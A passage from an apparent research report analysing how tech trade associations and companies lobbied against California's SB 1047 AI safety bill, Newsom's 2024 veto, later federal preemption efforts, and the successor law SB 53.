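Several later accounts do not clearly separate Google's spending on the journalism bill from its lobbying on AI regulation. CalMatters wrote in 2025 that Google's spending spree came while the company was fighting "a media bill and AI regulations". CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) referred to $10 million that Google had spent "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism". Google did lobby on both subjects, but a reader could easily conclude that millions went towards defeating SB 1047. Open Markets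 Institute's *Google Refines its 50-State Lobby Strategy As Tech Fight Moves to States* attributed the spending to the journalism bill, which is closer to the evidence.

Adding Google's total to CCIA's would also count the $7 million twice, because Google reported paying the money to the association and CCIA reported spending it.

Wiener himself did not think Google had put its main effort into SB 1047. He told CalMatters that the company's lobbying in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that its opposition was "much more online and on social media". A legislator whose bill was vetoed has reason to exaggerate the forces against it, so his account is fairly strong evidence. It is weaker evidence about lobbying after the bill passed, since Wiener would not have seen every approach to the governor's office.

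### Advertising against the bill

There is no documented case of a trade association paying for advertisements against SB 1047. Chamber of Progress had a campaign page and CalChamber had its poll, but the known advertising by associations that summer was about the journalism bills. Some paid advertising may have gone unnoticed, because the state's reports would not have linked it to the bill.

A year later, in 2025, TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen digital advertisements against AB 1064, a bill to restrict AI companion chatbots for children. Lima-Strong found them in Meta's public library of political advertisements. In them, TechNet warned that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation and leave teachers unable to prepare students for the future. TechNet's *AB 1018 will Harm Small Businesses, Deter Innovation and Undercut California's Economy* announced another campaign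 against a bill on automated decisions, with two video advertisements.

The sums were small compared with what Google had paid for the journalism campaign. Lima-Strong found that in the first half of 2025, TechNet and Chamber of Progress each spent nearly $200,000 on all their California lobbying, and CCIA spent $60,000. CCIA's $7 million in the summer of 2024 was therefore far outside its normal range, and it depended on a single member that had an urgent problem.

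### Opposing a bill through an association

Companies can also pay associations to oppose a bill on which they take no public position. A recent example is AB 566, a 2025 California bill that required web browsers to let users tell every site automatically not to share their data. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) reports that Google, which makes the Chrome browser, never publicly opposed the bill but emailed small business owners to ask them to sign a petition against it.

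The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that Google helps to fund. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, learned of Google's emails when reporters asked him about them. CalChamber openly opposed the bill, and Ronak Daylami, who had led its work on SB 1047, spoke against the bill to lawmakers. Google reported lobbying payments that year of almost $100,000 to CalChamber and $2,500 to TechNet, which also opposed the bill.

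These payments do not prove that Google bought CalChamber's position on AB 566, since the association lobbies on many bills and may have opposed this one anyway. But CalChamber's spokesperson declined to answer a question about the money, and the disclosure rules did not require Google or CalChamber to say which bill it was for. Small businesses were also more sympathetic opponents than Google would have been, much as the "small startup companies" in CalChamber's poll were more sympathetic than the developers of $100 million models.

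Google opposed SB 1047 under its own name and so had less need for such cover. The Connected Commerce Council's summer 2024 report listed SB 1327 but not SB 1047, so there is no evidence that Google used the council in the same way against SB 1047.

Other companies' positions are harder to establish. That summer Amazon paid the firm Ballard Partners $60,000 to lobby the legislature and the governor's office on six bills, including SB 1047, and to lobby the governor's office on alcohol policy. The filing does not show whether Amazon wanted the bill vetoed, amended or signed.

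## The veto letters and Newsom's decision

The associations began lobbying Newsom before the legislature had passed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to him on 22 August, asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Chamber of Progress organised the joint letter with NetChoice and six other groups. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates that letter to 27 August. CalChamber's coalition followed on 6 September, after both chambers had passed the bill.

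A fourth letter, *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), came from the software association SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) a week before CalChamber's veto request. SIIA's absence from CalChamber's request therefore did not mean that it had softened its position.

Newsom could sign or veto the bill but not amend it. The associations' letters to him therefore focused less on individual clauses than their letters to legislators had, and more on whether and when California should act.

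### The case for a veto

All the associations except those in Chamber of Progress's coalition argued that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. The U.S. Chamber called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. SIIA and CTA wanted the AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, to develop ways of measuring the risks first. CalChamber's coalition told Newsom in its *Request for Veto* (2024) that Congress's failures on privacy and social media didn't predict what would happen with AI, because the federal government was "taking action" on it.

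The action it cited was President Biden's 2023 executive order, companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and new guidance from the AI Safety Institute. Congress had passed none of this, and the next president could revoke the order. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported Wiener's view that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the days of floppy disks.

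Chamber of Progress's coalition relied more on the claim that the harms were "entirely theoretical". In the letter NetChoice published, the signatories pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, which is a weak objection to a bill meant to prevent the first such event. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if that were right, a person might still use a model to help build a weapon. CalChamber claimed more cautiously that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent".

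All four letters included the economic argument but few numbers. The U.S. Chamber quoted a McKinsey estimate that generative AI would add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy, without saying how much of that the bill would put at risk. SIIA and CTA said the bill would "inevitably" lead innovators to consider moving. CalChamber warned that investment would go to other technology hubs and put the lost tax revenue "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars".

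A loss of $90 million would be small by CalChamber's own figures. Government Technology's *How Big Tech Won Big Against Regulation in California This Year* cites a June 2024 CalChamber report that found the technology industry and the businesses it supports paid $56 billion in state taxes in 2022. The loss would be less than 0.2% of that. It could have been larger if a major developer had left, but CalChamber did not estimate that.

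Chamber of Progress's coalition made one new technical complaint. The $100 million threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing, which the coalition said was nearly impossible to establish because large customers negotiate their own prices. The complaint was reasonable but minor, since the bill let developers make a reasonable assessment of the price, and the exact price would have mattered only for models close to the threshold.

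Both coalitions told Newsom that the amendments had not helped enough. Chamber of Progress's group accepted that the bill's supporters had made the amendments in good faith, but said the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. CalChamber called the bill "broken at its core" but said it would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps building on the AI Safety Institute's standards. The U.S. Chamber was slightly less categorical, opposing the bill only "as drafted".

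### Quoting Newsom and his party

CalChamber also quoted Newsom's warning, at a May summit on generative AI in Berkeley, of the danger "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase a shiny object". It told him that SB 1047 was "precisely that bill". Newsom had been speaking about AI regulation in general, so the quotation showed that he was receptive to the argument, but not that he had applied it to SB 1047.

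Business groups seeking a veto from Newsom, a Democrat, cited Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill. On 15 August, eight House members from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, had asked him to veto it in a letter they admitted was unusual. The U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight. CalChamber ended its letter with Nancy Pelosi's description of the bill as "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

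Chamber of Progress's coalition quoted the eight members' objection that it was difficult or impossible to "certify certain outcomes" and presented it as a criticism of the duty to take reasonable care. But the members had written four days before the text with that duty appeared, and their words better fit the earlier standard, "reasonable assurance".

### Newsom's remarks in September

Newsom gave several hints before he decided. On 17 September, at a Salesforce conference, he said that California dominated AI and that he didn't "want to lose that". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and that he called some other AI bills "more surgical". According to Fortune (2024), he was particularly worried about the effect on open-source developers.

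The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) also quotes Newsom as saying SB 1047 was one of those bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He had listened backstage at the conference while two leaders in the field argued for and against signing it.

After the bill passed, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Pluribus News that he expected Newsom to veto it because the governor was mindful of the state economy and saw the technology industry as its "crown jewel".

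### What the veto message adopted and rejected

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September with a message of about three pages. The table compares his reasons with the associations' arguments.

| Argument | Made by | Newsom's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size is a poor measure of risk | CalChamber | Adopted: smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give "a false sense of security" |
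| The law should address uses, not the technology | CalChamber, Chamber of Progress's coalition | Partly adopted: he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, but did not say that only people who misuse AI should be responsible |
| California would lose companies and tax revenue | All four letters, in part | Partly adopted: he warned of curtailing innovation and noted that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies were in California, but did not mention departures or taxes |
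| Washington is already acting | U.S. Chamber, SIIA and CTA, CalChamber | Mostly rejected: he praised the AI Safety Institute's work, but said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act |
| The harms are theoretical or distant | Chamber of Progress's coalition, CalChamber | Rejected as a reason to wait, though he wanted rules based on evidence |
| Act later, by order or a new bill | CalChamber | Adopted: he promised to work with the legislature on new rules |
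| Amendments cannot repair the bill | Both coalitions | Left out |
| Liability for what others do, open source, checks on cloud customers | All four letters, in part | Left out, although he had raised open source on 17 September |

Newsom agreed more with Wiener than with the associations on whether to wait for Congress. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve."

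Newsom's objection to the size threshold is his closest match with the letters. Of the four, only CalChamber's argued that cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms while escaping the bill. Newsom's version has the same weakness, since it is a reason to cover more models. It also fits poorly with his second complaint, about use. A law based on use would regulate a system once it was in use, but someone could steal or misuse a dangerous model before then or outside any approved use. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that restricting uses after allowing unsafe development would leave the state with no way to enforce the restrictions.

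### Why a match does not prove influence

Newsom heard the same arguments from many sources. Brice's *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI urged him to leave regulation to the federal government and warned that businesses might leave the state. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher and startup founder, argued publicly that the bill would harm innovation. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, said the bill would shut out people building on open-source models. The House Democrats called the science of AI risk immature and said the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes, an objection close to Newsom's call for evidence.

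Newsom also heard from the bill's supporters. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry asked him to sign it. Chamber of Progress replied with an AI-generated rock song urging him to "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

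Newsom's own views are another explanation for the veto. In 2013 he wrote an enthusiastic book about technology in government, and he had warned against over-regulating AI months before any veto letter arrived. CalChamber quoted that warning in its letter, so Newsom had partly influenced the letter. Kovacevich also based his prediction on what Newsom already believed.

The associations' opposition did not reliably stop a bill. That same month, Newsom signed SB 976, which restricts addictive social media feeds for children, although Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it. The SB 1047 veto letters may have given him arguments or reassured him that a veto would have broad business support, but the evidence does not separate their effect from that of the companies, researchers and politicians who also wanted a veto.

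### After the veto

CalChamber thanked Newsom and offered to work with him on the "safety and transparency of frontier AI models", but asked for rules that conformed to national standards. CCIA (2024) welcomed the veto of a bill it called "heavy-handed and misguided" and, in the same statement, complained that Newsom had signed SB 976. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), which had signed CalChamber's letter, repeated that the bill would have regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

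SIIA thanked the governor for considering the concerns in its letter, as any lobby might, but Newsom had rejected its main argument, that regulation should be left chiefly to the federal government.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group published a statement in which its chief executive, Ahmad Thomas, said the group had been "fully aligned with the aims of the proposal". A month earlier, however, it had signed a letter calling the harms the bill aimed to prevent entirely theoretical.

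CalChamber did not change its account of SB 1047 after the veto. *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, its January 2025 issue guide, still said the bill would have made developers guarantee that their models never caused certain harms. The guide also reprinted most of the veto message, including the passage in which Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

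### Washington after 2024

On 20 January 2025, less than four months after the veto, President Trump revoked the executive order CalChamber had relied on, undercutting its claim that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. CalChamber had partly anticipated this. It had urged Newsom not to let the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" hurry him, because California could still act the next year whoever won. That proved right, but it was a reason to delay and did not support the claim about federal action.

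Congress did not fill the gap either. Lofgren had welcomed the veto, saying that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Pelosi and other members of Congress who had sought the veto to lead on national rules, starting with provisions of SB 1047 that they had praised (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

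Much of the federal effort that followed aimed to restrict state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, opposed a renewed moratorium and a proposed executive order against state laws. Trump signed such an order in December, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

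A bipartisan proposal in June 2026 came closer to the trade the associations had described, in which national rules would replace state ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) named the draft's sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The 269-page draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That is twice as often as SB 1047 would have required. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

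The dispute was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) described a campaign against every federal attempt at preemption since the previous December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the elections might bring a federal standard. There was still no national standard two years after the associations told Newsom that the federal government was acting.

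### Were the harms theoretical?

Some evidence of the risk existed before the letters. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next AI bill, described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Following such instructions in a laboratory is much harder than obtaining them, so the exercise showed only a possible route to harm.

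The committee's other example supports Newsom and CalChamber's argument that smaller models can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The system was specialised, unlike the large general models SB 1047 covered.

In their own documents, developers then moved away from the claim that the risks were merely theoretical. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, and in February 2026 it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. In all three cases the company described the decision as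 a precaution and said it lacked definitive proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

The evidence of misuse is firmer in cybersecurity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The campaign fell far short of SB 1047's definition of a critical harm. The coalition's statement that no model had caused mass casualties still holds, but the companies developing the technology have begun to take precautions against that outcome.

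### SB 53, the bill next year

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise on new rules. He chose Li, one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, to lead the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their final report, published in June 2025, nevertheless recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

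| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Release | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish risk assessments, with no ban on release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
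| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Dropped |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Included | Kept |

SB 53 also added a requirement that developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 1047's cap on a first penalty, for the cheapest model it would have covered, was ten times SB 53's cap.

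The new law kept the 10^26 threshold, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most prominently, and added a test of company size. The Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions from 2027, but SB 1047 had also allowed updates. Newsom accepted the threshold in a law with lighter duties, so he probably vetoed SB 1047 more because of its heavier duties than because of how it measured risk.

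### The associations and SB 53

CalChamber had offered to support a bill in 2025, but the committee's analysis of 11 September listed CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet as opposed to this one unless Wiener amended it. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and CTA were opposed outright. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other leading developers already did. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments made the week before.

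CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote in a milder tone than in 2024, thanking Wiener for "meaningful improvements". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, better protection of trade secrets, and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", although $1 million was the maximum and the fine depended on the severity of the violation.

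They also raised developer size again, this time complaining that the bill was too lenient on smaller developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and warned of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". A year earlier, CalChamber had told Newsom that the threats did not appear imminent. The complaint about size had support from Newsom's experts, who had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. But smaller developers that crossed the computing threshold still had to report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

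The legislative history of SB 53 is better evidence of the opponents' influence than the veto. The committee wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included dropping the audits planned for 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The last change worsened the problem the associations had raised about smaller developers, so they did not get everything they wanted. The committee does not say which opponent secured which change.

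On the day Newsom signed SB 53, NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025) asked him to veto five other bills.

### Would companies have left?

Because of the veto, the prediction that developers would leave California if SB 1047 became law was never tested. SB 53 is a poor substitute test because its duties are lighter and large developers already met many of them voluntarily. A developer that stayed in California under SB 53 might still have left over SB 1047's compulsory audits and the possibility of being banned from releasing its model.

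In the letter, Lilly called California "the heart of tech innovation in the United States" and said that money from technology companies had helped the state close a large budget deficit the year before. This supports the associations' claim that California had a great deal to lose, but it isn't evidence that SB 1047 would have caused the loss.

The fear of conflicting state rules is better supported. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days, and penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. SB 53 offers a partial remedy by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, but this would help only if the federal government adopted such a rule.
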